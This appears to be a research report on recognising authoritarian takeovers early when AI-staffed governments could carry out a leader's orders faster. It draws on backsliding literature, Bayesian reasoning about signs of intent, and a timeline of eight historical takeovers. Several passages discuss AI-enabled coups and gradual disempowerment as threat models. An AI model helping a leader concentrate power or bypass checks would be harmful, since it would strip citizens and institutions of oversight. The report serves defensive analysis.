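# Detecting an authoritarian takeover in time when AI speeds up its execution

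## How elected leaders dismantle democracy, and why delay has protected it

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of democratic institutions by officeholders, usually step by step. These institutions include courts, legislatures, the press and the bodies that run elections. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines it slightly more broadly, as the state-led debilitation or elimination of any political institution that sustains an existing democracy.

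Elected leaders who dismantled democracy have usually needed months or years to do it. A leader who wants to escape the control of judges and voters has to change laws, replace officials and find people willing to carry out orders, and those people can delay, refuse or talk to a journalist. Governments have begun to hand some official work to artificial intelligence (AI). Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, argue that if AI widely replaced civil servants, a leader could change a government's behaviour almost at once. Whether anyone would still have time to stop a takeover depends partly on what made past takeovers slow.

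### From coups to legal change

Bermeo sorts backsliding into six varieties. Three have declined since the Cold War, and each has a subtler counterpart that has persisted or grown. Officers who seize power now mostly promise early elections, whereas their predecessors set no end date. Blatant fraud on election day has become rarer, while incumbents more often gain an unfair advantage months ahead, for instance by packing the electoral commission or keeping rivals off the ballot. Most important for this report, the self-coup, in which a freely elected chief executive suspends the constitution outright and takes power all at once, has largely given way to executive aggrandizement.

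Executive aggrandizement is backsliding in which an elected leader removes checks on the executive, often by legal means. For Bermeo, its defining feature is that every change goes through legal channels, either by a vote or by the lawful decree of someone who won a free election, so the leader can present it as the voters' will. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters endorsed President Rafael Correa's proposal to elect an assembly to write a new constitution. The assembly then forced the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its lawmaking.

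Bermeo counted five self-coups by elected leaders in the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) lists 147 self-coups worldwide from 1950 to 2022, but that count includes leaders of non-democracies. Sudden takeover attempts have continued since Bermeo wrote. Tunisia's elected president closed parliament in 2021, and South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024. *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won 2025) recounts that he ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of the parliament. A warning system therefore has to handle both sudden and gradual takeovers.

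Riedl, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, divide executive aggrandizement by the route a leader takes. The most common is legislative capture, where a disciplined ruling party passes the laws that weaken courts and critics. A popular leader without a majority may instead go over the legislature's head with referendums, which they call plebiscitary override. A leader who has neither a majority nor enough support to win a referendum may attempt an executive power grab: a self-coup, or a slower accumulation of decrees, loyalist appointments and selective use of tax offices and police. (They add a fourth route, elite collusion, in which rival elites share power at the citizens' expense without necessarily strengthening the executive.)

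These routes depend on officials to different degrees. A leader with a parliamentary majority can change the law, and officials who then obey are acting legally. A leader who rules by decree needs ministries, police and soldiers to comply when the legal basis for compliance is weakest. Leaders also switch routes. Riedl and colleagues find that incumbents who have captured the legislature often turn to decrees and coercion later.

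Consolidation is the point after which courts, legislature and elections can no longer realistically remove or restrain the leader. A leader can break the constitution without reaching that point, as in South Korea, where the National Assembly voted against martial law within a day and the president gave way. Elections can also continue after consolidation. At the end of 2015, Bermeo cited the Venezuelan opposition's supermajority in the legislature as a sign that voters can still win back power where some electoral competition survives. Riedl and colleagues, writing a decade later, report that the opposition beat President Nicolás Maduro by a wide margin in the unofficial results of the 2024 presidential election, and that he rejected them. The 2015 win had suggested that Venezuela had not yet reached consolidation, and perhaps it hadn't at the time. Observers can often identify consolidation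 with confidence only in hindsight, which makes it hard to warn of it beforehand.

### What happens to an order after the leader signs it

Implementation lag is the time between a leader's decision and its effect across the state. *With the Stroke of a Pen* (Mayer, 2001) quotes the best-known description of it, from President Harry Truman. Truman predicted that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would say "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen.

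Suppose, for example, that a president faces an election in nine months. She signs an order requiring the broadcasting ministry to inspect all 200 independent radio stations within sixty days and suspend the licence of any that "endangers public order".

The order goes first to the ministry's lawyers, who have to find a statute that lets the minister suspend a licence without a hearing. If they find none, they can send the draft back with questions, which delays it by a week or two, or refuse to approve it, so that the minister has to overrule them in writing. Either response produces a memorandum that a judge or a parliamentary committee may one day read.

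If the minister presses on, the order reaches the head of licensing. She has to find inspectors and money, write instructions for the regional offices, and decide what other work to drop. She can put the order at the bottom of the pile, decline to sign the instructions, or tell a member of parliament about it. Much of the delay at this level has no political motive. Bridget Dooling, a former deputy chief of the US office that reviews federal regulations, explains in Government Executive's *Sometimes, Executive Orders Are No More Powerful Than Tweets* (2019) that orders meet resistance because people face competing demands and greatly prefer the status quo, not necessarily because the staff are subversive.

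An inspector then visits a radio station to decide whether a phone-in programme endangers public order. He can report that it does not, or ask his office what the phrase means and wait for an answer. He can also tell the station's owner that the order came from the top of the government, and the owner will call a lawyer and a newspaper. By now a few hundred people know about the order. What was supposed to take sixty days has taken five months, the first stations are in court, and the election is four months away.

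There is indirect evidence that real orders behave something like this. Kennedy (2014), in *Executive orders are not always effective*, looked at US presidents' orders from 1989 to 2011 and checked whether an agency later published a final rule that cited the order as part of its authority. The chance for any one order was just under 2.5 percent, but many orders, such as those that set up advisory committees, call for no rule. Among orders that named an agency and asked it for a formal rule, about 67 percent produced one, so roughly a third of the most explicit instructions did not. Kennedy's measure leaves out compliance that needs no rule, and it does not record how long agencies took.

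Kennedy also found that agencies responded less when their head was ideologically far from the president, while the ideology of the agency as a whole made no noticeable difference. Agencies with a larger share of political appointees also responded less, possibly because the appointees managed less competently, though Kennedy calls that explanation speculative. In *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, a study of 103 orders, Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025) found that agencies with structural protection from presidential control respond less to orders drawn up without their input. A leader who wants obedience may therefore shorten the lag by replacing a few people at the top with allies, but may lengthen it, at least for a while, by filling the ranks with loyalists.

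### How far officials can be relied on

In the invented case, the lawyers, the manager and the inspector all had some wish to resist, but real officials vary. Researchers often describe officials' options with the economist Albert Hirschman's terms exit, voice and loyalty. Moynihan notes in *How Polarization and Democratic Backsliding Affect Public Sector Recruitment* that others have added neglect, resistance and sabotage.

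The findings from Brazil are fairly encouraging. Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) ran two list experiments with 557 federal treasury attorneys under a far-right president. In a list experiment, respondents say how many items on a list apply to them without saying which, so they don't have to admit to any particular one. Many of the attorneys were willing to shirk when given antidemocratic directives, and fewer were willing to sabotage them. Other research on Brazilian officials, summarised in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, found that open resistance was more likely where colleagues and professional associations offered support.

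Evidence from Israel is less reassuring. Alon-Barkat, Gilad and colleagues (2025), in *Career Civil Servants’ Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding*, surveyed and interviewed mid-level and senior civil servants about the government's 2023 plan to curb the Supreme Court and replace career legal advisers with political appointees. Officials disagreed, much as other citizens did, on whether the plan threatened democracy. Those who thought it did were more inclined to leave government and less inclined to speak up or work hard. Working less hard may slow an order down, but resigning can speed it up by opening the post to someone more willing to carry it out.

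Officials' ability to delay a leader also seems to weaken as backsliding proceeds. A Rutgers University brief, *When Democracy Weakens, Fair Government Follows*, reports that across 85 countries between 1996 and 2022, backsliding was associated with declines in merit-based hiring and impartial administration. The causation could run both ways. But if backsliding does weaken officials' ability to delay, a leader's later orders will meet less resistance than the early ones, and a defender who extrapolates from the early delays will overestimate the time left.

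### What defenders do with the time

Delay lets evidence build up. Early moves in a legislative capture can look innocuous, such as a change in parliamentary procedure or a long bill that mixes harmless clauses with damaging ones. Riedl and colleagues observe that the pattern becomes clearer once laws openly suppress rights or shield the government from scrutiny. Similarly, forty suspended radio licences, all belonging to critical stations, are harder to explain as ordinary enforcement than a single suspension.

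Delay also gives courts time to rule. South Korea's Constitutional Court expedited its trial of the president and still needed 111 days to remove him (Hong 2025, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). In the United States, when a Harvard Kennedy School explainer discussed the executive orders from the first hundred days of President Trump's second term, litigants had challenged almost 30 percent of them, and judges were still deciding which could take effect.

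Riedl and colleagues call electoral resistance to legislative capture potentially effective but "necessarily lagged", because voters and opposition parties can undo the capture only at an election, and they do not control when elections are held. In the meantime, the leader's allies may reconsider. After Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's 2022 presidential election and refused to accept the result, many in his party accepted it because they had won state and congressional seats in the same election. A faction of Brazil's military resisted internal efforts to mount a coup. Malawi's military also refused to go along with attempted power grabs.

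Slowness can also hurt defenders. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, conclude from sixteen cases that incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions. Bermeo similarly argues that gradual erosion often lacks a single event that would provoke a common response, and that changes to district boundaries or voter registration seem too arcane to bring crowds into the streets. When troops are at a parliament's doors, there is much less room to dispute what is happening. A faster takeover might therefore be easier to recognise but leave less time to respond, and it isn't obvious in advance which effect would matter more.

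Gamboa argues in *How Oppositions Fight Back* that radical resistance outside institutions risks strengthening the autocrat, and that moderate work through institutions is safer. But institutional methods such as litigation, legislation and election campaigns are slow. If there is less time for them, defenders may have to choose between using these methods too late and turning to faster, radical resistance that could make matters worse.

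### The same delay obstructs legitimate governments

Officials can use the same means to stall lawful orders as unlawful ones. When Truman ordered the US military to desegregate, he too depended on departments to carry out the order. A government elected on a promise to reform the police or the tax office can fairly expect the reform to happen within its term. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that AI could help new leaders carry out their voters' wishes quickly.

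Obstruction can also provoke the attacks on democracy it is supposed to prevent. Correa's three elected predecessors all lost office early under pressure from the media, protesters, legislators and judges, and Bermeo sees his later attacks on such institutions as a predictable reaction. South Korea's president defended martial law by citing the opposition's 22 impeachment motions against his appointees and its rejection of his budget. The Constitutional Court rejected that defence, but it also faulted the opposition for repeated obstruction and failing to seek compromise.

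*Administrative responses to democratic backsliding* (2024) describes the dilemma of civil servants who learned to carry out their elected superiors' choices neutrally and have little to guide them when obedience may make them accomplices. In the invented ministry, the lawyer's question about which statute permits the suspension is worth keeping under any government. A three-week wait for a signature from someone on holiday helps democracy only by accident. Both kinds of delay have helped defenders against past takeovers, but only the legal check is a reason to want a slow state.

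### The response chain and the warning margin

Defenders also need time to complete their response chain, the steps between an attack and its remedy: noticing, agreeing on what is happening, deciding what to do, and making a remedy take effect. In the radio case, a newspaper prints the leaked order. Opposition parties, broadcasters and perhaps some of the president's allies then have to agree that this is an attack on the press and not a licensing dispute. Somebody decides to sue, or to call a vote in parliament. The chain ends only when the stations are back on air, which requires the ministry to obey the judge. In Tunisia, the chain reached a decision, but the remedy never took effect. Judges protested against the president's intervention in the courts and ruled against him, but he ignored their rulings, and Riedl and colleagues note that no other body existed to enforce them.

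The warning margin is the time from the first visible sign to consolidation, minus the time the response chain takes. It must be positive for defenders who start at the first sign to finish while the courts, legislature and elections they rely on can still constrain the leader. Because the margin is measured from the first visible sign, secret preparation shortens it. A public sign that everyone explains away also shortens it, because agreement then takes longer. The title of a European Center for Populism Studies interview sums up Gamboa's view of past cases: *By the Time the Authoritarian Threat Becomes Evident, It’s Usually Too Late*.

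Human officials have slowed past takeovers. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that seizing power has so far required many people's support, and that AI workforces could remove that need. If AI carried out a leader's orders faster, the leader could consolidate power sooner, but court timetables and election dates would stay the same unless someone changed them beforehand. Stopping a takeover would then depend on whether defenders can start responding at the first visible sign and finish before the leader consolidates power.

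## Judging intent from statements, appointments and laws

The warning margin starts at the first visible sign, but defenders still have to decide what the sign means. A president who adds four judges to the constitutional court may want to clear its backlog, or she may want to fill it with allies. Nobody can observe her intent, so defenders have to infer it from what she has said, whom she has appointed and what her laws would let her do. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, describe how defenders of democracy disagree over whether a threat exists at all. Defenders know what a violent takeover or a totalitarian ideology looks like, but they find it harder to interpret a threat that uses apparently legal means.

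### Tests of loyalty to democracy

The political scientist Juan Linz judged politicians by how they behave. In *The Breakdown of Democratic Regimes* (1978), he distinguished loyal oppositions, which keep to democratic rules, from disloyal ones, which would abandon them, and placed semi-loyal politicians in between. An encyclopedia article, *Juan José Linz*, lists three signs from his test: refusing to disavow violence unambiguously, being ready to curtail civil liberties, and denying the legitimacy of an elected government.

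Semi-loyal politicians are the hardest to identify. In an extract from a later book, published in the German monthly Blätter, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt observe that such politicians never take part in openly antidemocratic acts but, unlike loyal democrats, don't always condemn them clearly. Venezuela's former president Rafael Caldera seems to fit. He apparently had no plan to become an authoritarian himself, but he helped one, Hugo Chávez. On the night of Chávez's failed coup in 1992, Caldera spoke in congress in sympathy with the rebels' cause. He won the presidency the next year and then dropped the charges against Chávez, whom he regarded as a passing fad.

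Linz also thought disloyal and semi-loyal oppositions were common in democracies, according to Democracy Paradox's *Juan Linz* (2020). Their presence alone doesn't justify much alarm, because some democracies that have them survive.

Levitsky and Ziblatt (2018), in *How Democracies Die*, developed Linz's unfinished test into four indicators, with fifteen questions under them:

- Rejecting democratic rules. The evidence includes proposing to cancel elections, endorsing a coup or refusing to accept credible results.
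- Denying that opponents are legitimate. Calling rivals subversive counts, as does baselessly calling them criminals or foreign agents.
- Tolerating or encouraging violence, for example through ties to armed gangs or a refusal to condemn supporters' attacks.
- Being ready to curtail opponents' civil liberties, including those of the media. Support for wider libel laws or limits on protest counts, and so does praise for repression abroad.

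One positive indicator is enough for concern. The two political scientists want party leaders to keep anyone who meets one off the ticket and out of alliances, but they do not propose a ban.

The indicators work best on politicians with a record of antidemocratic acts. Hitler had led a failed putsch, Mussolini's Blackshirts had used paramilitary violence, and Chávez had tried to overthrow a government six years before he won an election. In such cases the signs were plain, but people could still underestimate the danger. Franz von Papen, who helped make Hitler chancellor, expected to have him cornered within two months.

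The outcomes of these cases are also already known. Judging how well a sign predicts harm requires counting the politicians who showed it and did no harm. Levitsky and Ziblatt come closer to this with a count from Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela, where voters chose fifteen presidents from 1990 to 2012. Five were populist outsiders, who often show such signs, and all five went on to weaken democratic institutions. How useful it is as a warning that a candidate is a populist outsider also depends on how many of the other ten presidents did the same.

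Hungary's Viktor Orbán is the best-known example of a leader whose authoritarian turn observers failed to foresee. His party, Fidesz, began as a group of liberal democrats, and Levitsky and Ziblatt say that he governed democratically from 1998 to 2002, which made his turn after 2010 "a genuine surprise". However, the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele argues in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) that his autocratic tendencies were already visible in his first term, but his coalition partners refused to support his more radical initiatives. If she is right, his acceptable conduct in those four years was mainly evidence that he lacked the votes to act otherwise.

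There is also some doubt about how much politicians' attitudes matter. Treisman (2021) calls the evidence that elite norms of tolerance and cooperation protect democracy "far from unequivocal". On close examination, the most systematic analysis he could find showed only that a radicalised, authoritarian military raises the risk of a coup in Latin America.

### Laws that look ordinary one at a time

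Scheppele's own test concerns what leaders do in office. She uses the term "autocratic legalism" for leaders' use of election victories and legal change to dismantle the constitutional system they inherited. She would suspect an elected leader of this once he launches a concerted and sustained attack on the institutions that check him or the rules that hold him to account, even if he cites his mandate.

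The choice of test can change the date of a warning by years. In 1999 Chávez called a constituent assembly, elected under rules that gave his party 95 percent of the seats for 60 percent of the vote. Scheppele counts this as part of an attack on the constitutional system. Levitsky and Ziblatt call the resulting constitution democratic and date his first clear steps towards authoritarianism to 2003, when he stalled a referendum on removing him.

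Such disagreements arise because the same legal step can serve opposite purposes. Varol (2015) coined the term "stealth authoritarianism" for keeping power through legal mechanisms that democracies also use. After the Cold War, open repression had more serious consequences for leaders, and they learned to use much less of it. Scheppele describes how employers dismiss the government's opponents, officials deny them benefits on technical grounds, and newspapers that support the opposition lose their advertising. The victims understand that they are being pressured, but an outsider could mistake their treatment for bad luck.

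Courts provide the clearest examples. Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and then Orbán added judges to their constitutional courts and gave those courts many more cases at the same time. More cases plausibly require more judges, so critics could not tell whether the two leaders were packing the courts or supporting them. Orbán's government also opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies by lowering the retirement age for judges. That change looks like personnel policy to anyone who doesn't know that Hungary's most senior judges ran its lower courts.

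Scheppele calls a state assembled in this way a Frankenstate, after Frankenstein's monster. The subtitle of *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013) is "Why governance checklists do not work", and her later essay gives an example. In the United States, politicians draw electoral districts to favour their own party, but the districts must be nearly equal in size. Germany lets district sizes vary by up to 15 percent either side of the average, but its proportional system brings each party's seats back into line with its votes. A leader who combines American partisan districting with German variation in district size, and leaves out both countries' safeguards, can steal an election. Someone who checked each rule separately would find that a respectable democracy uses it, and could miss the danger of combining them.

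A reviewer has to consider how a new law works with existing ones. It also helps to know what governments abroad have done. Egypt's government under Mohamed Morsi, for example, proposed lowering the judicial retirement age, as Hungary had done. But Scheppele notes in *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, that aspiring autocrats adapt borrowed tricks to their own legal systems, so a list of suspicious provisions will go out of date.

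### Why citizens who oppose autocracy may re-elect an autocrat

Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025) model this ambiguity formally in *A Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing*. In their model, a government carries out a reform that may later allow it to act against the rule of law, and citizens decide whether to replace the government. Nalepa (2020) describes an earlier version of the model in more detail in *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding*.

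That version has an incumbent, a representative citizen and a challenger. The incumbent is either an ideological conservative, who wants the reform for its own sake, or a closet autocrat. The citizen cannot tell which, though she has some idea of the odds. She knows the challenger is a democrat, but he is a liberal whose policies may be far from her own.

In the first period, the incumbent sets policy only on ordinary left-right questions, such as what to do about judges who served under communism. That choice also determines how much he could do in a second term. The citizen then votes, and the winner decides how far to move toward authoritarianism. A closet autocrat who wants to be re-elected makes the same first-period choice as an ideological conservative, so that choice doesn't help the citizen tell them apart.

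Nalepa assumes that the citizen cares more about democracy than about any left-right policy. A calculation much simpler than the model shows why she may still keep the incumbent. Let p be her probability that he is a closet autocrat, g what she gains from his policies if he is not, and L what she loses if he is. She keeps him when

(1 − p) × g > p × L, which means when p < g / (g + L).

If losing democracy is ten times as bad as the policy gain g is good, she keeps him as long as p is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. If polarisation then makes the challenger's policies so unattractive to her that g triples, her threshold rises to 3/13, or about 23 percent. She values democracy as much as before but now accepts more than twice the risk. In the full model too, a closet autocrat's chance of re-election rises with polarisation and falls as citizens become more suspicious.

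Nalepa argues that Poland fits the model. The country's judges had largely escaped lustration, the vetting of officials for ties to the communist secret police, because the Constitutional Tribunal struck down parliament's lustration laws. After the Law and Justice party won the 2015 election, it replaced judges on the Tribunal with sympathisers and described this as overdue decommunisation. A sincere anti-communist might have done the same. Her survey evidence suggests that people could approve of the party while being strongly committed to the rule of law, particularly if they believed the official reason for replacing the judges. A later survey experiment in Poland by Chiopris and colleagues also supported the model.

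The political scientist Milan Svolik has a competing explanation. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) summarises his model, in which voters with extreme policy preferences knowingly tolerate electoral manipulation to get policies they like. Nalepa found polarisation in Poland that supports Svolik's account, as well as beliefs that support her own, so both may be partly right. The difference matters considerably for a warning system, because better evidence could change the vote of a citizen who is unsure about the incumbent but would do little to sway one who already knows about the manipulation and accepts it.

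### Adding up the signs

Bayes' rule can combine uncertain signs of a government's intent. It starts with a prior, the probability, before any sign appears, that the government aims at authoritarian rule. Each sign has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the sign is if the government has that aim than if it does not. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds.

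Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of governments with a certain background aim at authoritarian rule, which makes the odds 1 to 19. A government with this background packs a court, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 4, and then puts a party official in charge of the election commission, a sign with a ratio of 3. If the signs are independent, the odds become 12 to 19, a probability of 12/31, or about 39 percent.

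Now suppose the second sign is a foreign institute's report on the same court-packing. It repeats what observers already knew, so its ratio is 1. The odds stay at 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17 percent. The citizen whose threshold was 23 percent would keep the government at 17 percent but vote it out at 39 percent. People can easily mistake many alarming articles about one law for separate signs.

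The signs in a Frankenstate depend on each other in the opposite way. Partisan district lines may have a ratio close to 1, since many democracies have them, and unequal districts may too. But when both occur without the usual safeguards, their combined ratio could be much higher than the product of their separate ratios, so multiplying those would understate the danger.

The reform in the model of Chiopris and colleagues makes a later attack easier. But if both kinds of incumbent would carry it out, its likelihood ratio is 1, and an observer who follows the rule should not become more suspicious. A request for emergency powers in a crisis can also be weak evidence of intent, because democratic leaders ask for such powers too when they need them. *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis*, by Jelnov and Senkov, models an incumbent who can respond to a crisis with restrictive measures. If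 he is a would-be dictator and neither the opposition nor the citizen protests, authoritarian rule begins.

### Partisan judges

The answer also depends heavily on the prior. With the same two independent signs, someone who starts at 1 percent ends at about 11 percent, and someone who starts at 20 percent ends at 75 percent. Supporters and opponents of a government can therefore agree on every fact, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to act. In practice, they probably disagree about the facts too.

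Levitsky told GZERO Media in a 2018 interview that Donald Trump had met all four indicators during the 2016 campaign, and that no other major-party candidate in the United States had done so. Trump's supporters could reasonably ask whether the scorers would have been as strict with a candidate they liked. American Affairs' *Authoritarianism Here?* observes that writers on the left and right have both warned of authoritarianism, often in hyperbolic language, about targets ranging from Trump's populism to surveillance during the Covid pandemic.

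The wording of the indicators makes them harder to score even-handedly. One question is whether politicians describe their rivals as "opposed to the existing constitutional order", and another is whether they call those rivals an existential threat. Neither contains the word "baselessly", which appears in the questions about calling rivals criminals or foreign agents. An opposition leader who correctly warns that the president is dismantling the constitution would seem to test positive.

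Citizens differ in what they mean by democracy. *Democracy I Like* found that German and Polish respondents differed mainly in how far they supported liberal democracy, and that these differences explained much of the variation in their reactions to undemocratic acts.

A false or exaggerated warning may help produce the behaviour it warns about. In *The Subversion Dilemma*, a study of 1,973 Americans, the partisans who most feared that the other party would subvert democracy were also the most willing to support subverting it themselves. Experiments that reduced these fears, which were often exaggerated, made partisans more committed to democratic norms.

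Observers can allow for an accuser's bias by asking how often the accuser would have raised the alarm anyway. Suppose an opposition party accuses 95 percent of would-be autocrats and 80 percent of other leaders. Its accusation has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which raises the probability that a leader is a would-be autocrat from 5 percent to 6 percent. A member of the leader's own party might speak out against only 20 percent of would-be autocrats, but against just 2 percent of other leaders. That warning has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability from 5 percent to 34 percent. These numbers are also invented, but defenders should probably pay particular attention to warnings from people who have something to lose by speaking out. Observers can also choose their questions before an election, apply them to every party and publish the answers, including those that embarrass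 their own side.

### When there is no plan to discover

All of these methods work only if the leader already intends to take over, and some leaders form that intention late. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) describes "opportunistic authoritarians", who win office with conventional appeals and later turn against democracy. Scheppele notes that Erdoğan and Russia's Vladimir Putin were in office for years before it was clear that they planned structural changes that would endanger constitutional democracy. They may have been hiding a plan or may not yet have had one, and their early speeches would look much the same either way.

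Forethought, a research organisation, argues in its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that leaders may form the aim of seizing power only once they have the means. A president who could not persuade the army to close parliament has little reason to consider closing it. If AI systems later gave her forces that would obey, she might start to consider it, and observers would have found no warning in her earlier record.

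Leaders can also damage democracy in pursuit of other goals. Grillo and Prato model incumbents who attack democratic institutions to become more popular, and show that they may do so even when most incumbents and most citizens dislike such attacks. Grillo and colleagues add that an incumbent who cares only about policy may still manipulate elections to get the policies they want.

In the extreme case, nobody intends a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence as AI takes over work in the economy and the state. Institutions that no longer need citizens' labour or cooperation would have less reason to serve them. A minister might automate radio licensing only to save money, but her successor would inherit a ministry with fewer people who could refuse an order.

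### Watching intent, acts or capability

Despite these gaps, signs of intent have the great advantage that they can appear before a politician takes office. After two authoritarian parties won almost 20 percent of the vote in Belgium's 1936 election, the Catholic Party screened its candidates for sympathy with one of them, the Rex Party, expelled extremists and refused to ally with Rex. Levitsky and Ziblatt credit such choices with keeping authoritarians out of power until the Nazi occupation. The Catholic Party did not need evidence that would meet a court's standard, because a party can choose its partners freely. Suspending an elected president on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

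Tracking acts requires less guesswork about intent. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *DEED ACE Codebook* (2025) sorts events into categories such as weakening the judiciary, manipulating the civil service and rejecting election results. It also covers opposition conduct, such as election boycotts. An observer can record that a government dismissed the head of the election commission without deciding why. But single acts remain ambiguous, and a pattern takes time to form. Svolik writes in *Polarization versus Democracy* that the measures typical of executive takeovers are unambiguous "when taken together and observed over time". By the time the monitoring organisation Freedom House downgraded Hungary to Partly Free in 2019, Orbán had governed for two terms. If AI let a government do in weeks what used to take years, the pattern might become clear only after the government had consolidated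 power.

Capability is what a leader could do if she chose to. In Grillo and colleagues' general framework, an incumbent who has not yet attacked democracy can choose policies between −z and z, where z reflects the limits that institutions impose. A successful attack of size r widens the range to between −(z + r) and z + r. Observers can often estimate from the text of a law how much the range has widened, without knowing which policy the incumbent will pick.

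In Hungary, a capability check would have given a warning on election night in 2010. Fidesz had won 68 percent of the seats with 53 percent of the vote, and parliament could amend the constitution with a single two-thirds vote. Orbán's first term had given little warning, at least on Levitsky and Ziblatt's reading, and his new government had not yet acted. But a capability check would also flag many governments that do no harm. Britain's parliament can override its courts and has long had little separation from the executive, yet Britain is still a democracy. A leader's power is therefore poor evidence of her intent. It is a better reason for precautions that apply to every government, such as requiring a judge's approval before any minister can suspend a broadcaster, because people can support them without agreeing that the current minister is dangerous.

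## How long past takeovers took

The size of Orbán's majority was public on election night in 2010, and he governed for sixteen years before voters removed him. Hitler turned a coalition cabinet into a one-party state in less than six months. An average duration would hide that difference, and a warning system has to work in both situations.

### Eight cases side by side

The table's warning column lists each leader's first act in office that drew wide criticism at the time, so it leaves out Hitler's 1923 putsch and Chávez's failed 1992 coup. Choosing that act and dating consolidation both take some judgement.

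| Case | Taking office | First widely noted warning | Capture of courts or electoral body | Consolidation or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (Hitler) | 30 January 1933 | 28 February 1933: decree suspending civil liberties | 7 April 1933: law permitting dismissal of judges and other officials | Consolidation by 14 July 1933, when only one party remained legal |
| Peru (Fujimori) | 28 July 1990 | Late 1991: clash with Congress over security decrees | April 1992: dismissal of senior judges after the self-coup of 5 April | Consolidation disputed; he fell in November 2000 |
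| Venezuela (Chávez, then Maduro) | 2 February 1999 | August 1999: constituent assembly claims power over courts and congress | May 2004: law adding 12 seats to the 20-seat supreme court | Consolidation disputed, between 2004 and 2017 |
| Hungary (Orbán) | 29 May 2010 | Autumn 2010: limits on the Constitutional Court's powers | 2010–11: new election commissioners, four extra constitutional judges | Reversal began with his election defeat in April 2026 |
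| Turkey (Erdoğan) | March 2003, four months after his party's victory | Disputed, between 2002 and 2013 | September 2010: referendum enlarging the Constitutional Court and judicial council | Consolidation disputed, between 2016 and 2018 |
| Poland (Law and Justice) | 16 November 2015 | Late 2015: contested appointments to the Constitutional Tribunal | December 2016: government's choice becomes Tribunal president | Reversal began with the party's election defeat in October 2023 |
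| El Salvador (Bukele) | 1 June 2019 | 9 February 2020: soldiers enter the legislature | 1 May 2021: new legislature dismisses the constitutional judges | Consolidation between September 2021 and July 2025 |
| Tunisia (Saied) | 23 October 2019 | 25 July 2021: president suspends parliament | February–April 2022: new judicial council and electoral commission | Consolidation by July 2022, with a new constitution |

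The time from warning to capture ranged from 38 days in Germany to nearly five years in Venezuela. It was a little over six months in Tunisia, about a year in Poland and almost fifteen months in El Salvador.

How long the takeover in Turkey took depends on when one thinks it began. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, in *Episodes of regime transformation*, date the start of Turkey's decline to 2007. They note that other scholars point to the intimidation of journalists soon after the 2002 election, and that the crackdown on the Gezi Park protests in 2013 gave a clear indication. An observer who became worried in 2007 had three years before the 2010 referendum that reshaped the courts, while one convinced only by the Gezi crackdown would have recognized the decline three years after that referendum.

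### Where the time went in Germany and Hungary

The Nazis spent very little time drafting the laws they used in their takeover. The Reichstag building burned on the evening of 27 February 1933. The next day President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended free speech, free assembly and protection from arbitrary arrest. On 20 March the cabinet agreed on the text of the Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without parliament.

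Passing the Enabling Act took three more days. It needed a two-thirds majority, and the Nazis had won only 44 percent of the vote in the 5 March election. The government kept all 81 Communist deputies out of the chamber, stormtroopers surrounded the building, and the Catholic Centre Party voted yes. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against.

Some officials had been replaced before Hitler took office. In July 1932 Papen, then chancellor, had removed the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest state, so the Prussian police already answered to the national government when Hermann Göring took charge of them. Göring replaced police chiefs in February 1933 and enrolled some 50,000 auxiliaries, mostly from paramilitary groups. A law of 7 April let the government dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome officials. Most of the others stayed and did as the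 new government asked. About 1.6 million people, many of them civil servants, joined the Nazi Party between Hitler's appointment and the start of May.

Securing compliance took longest. The government banned the Social Democrats in June 1933, the remaining parties dissolved themselves, and a law of 14 July prohibited new ones. But in December, Germany's highest criminal court acquitted four of the five men accused of burning the Reichstag. The government responded by setting up a People's Court for treason cases the following April. President Hindenburg could legally dismiss Hitler until Hindenburg died in August 1934, and soldiers swore an oath to Hitler personally only after that. The president and generals could still threaten Hitler's position for a year after the courts, legislature and elections had lost their power to remove him.

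Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, also wrote laws quickly. Its members often introduced important bills in their own names, which avoided the consultation that a ministry's bill required. They submitted an entire constitution on 14 March 2011, and parliament adopted it 35 days later by 262 votes to 44. Smaller changes were faster. When the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax on 26 October 2010, Fidesz proposed the same day to limit the court's jurisdiction over budget and tax laws, and parliament approved the limit three weeks later. Fidesz had a two-thirds majority, so it didn't have to bargain for votes.

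Orbán took years to replace people, mainly because many of them held fixed terms. Parliament added seats to the Constitutional Court and filled old ones as terms ended, and by 2013 Fidesz had chosen a majority of the judges. Ordinary officials were easier to remove because, from July 2010, the government could dismiss many of them without giving a reason. The Constitutional Court annulled that rule in February 2011 but left it in force until the end of May, so managers had almost eleven months to use it. The court also struck down a lower retirement age for judges in July 2012, but many of the affected judges had already left.

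It is harder to say when Orbán secured compliance, because he did not ban the opposition or imprison its leaders. One possible date is 2018. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies Hungary as an electoral autocracy from that year, meaning that its multiparty elections were not free and fair.

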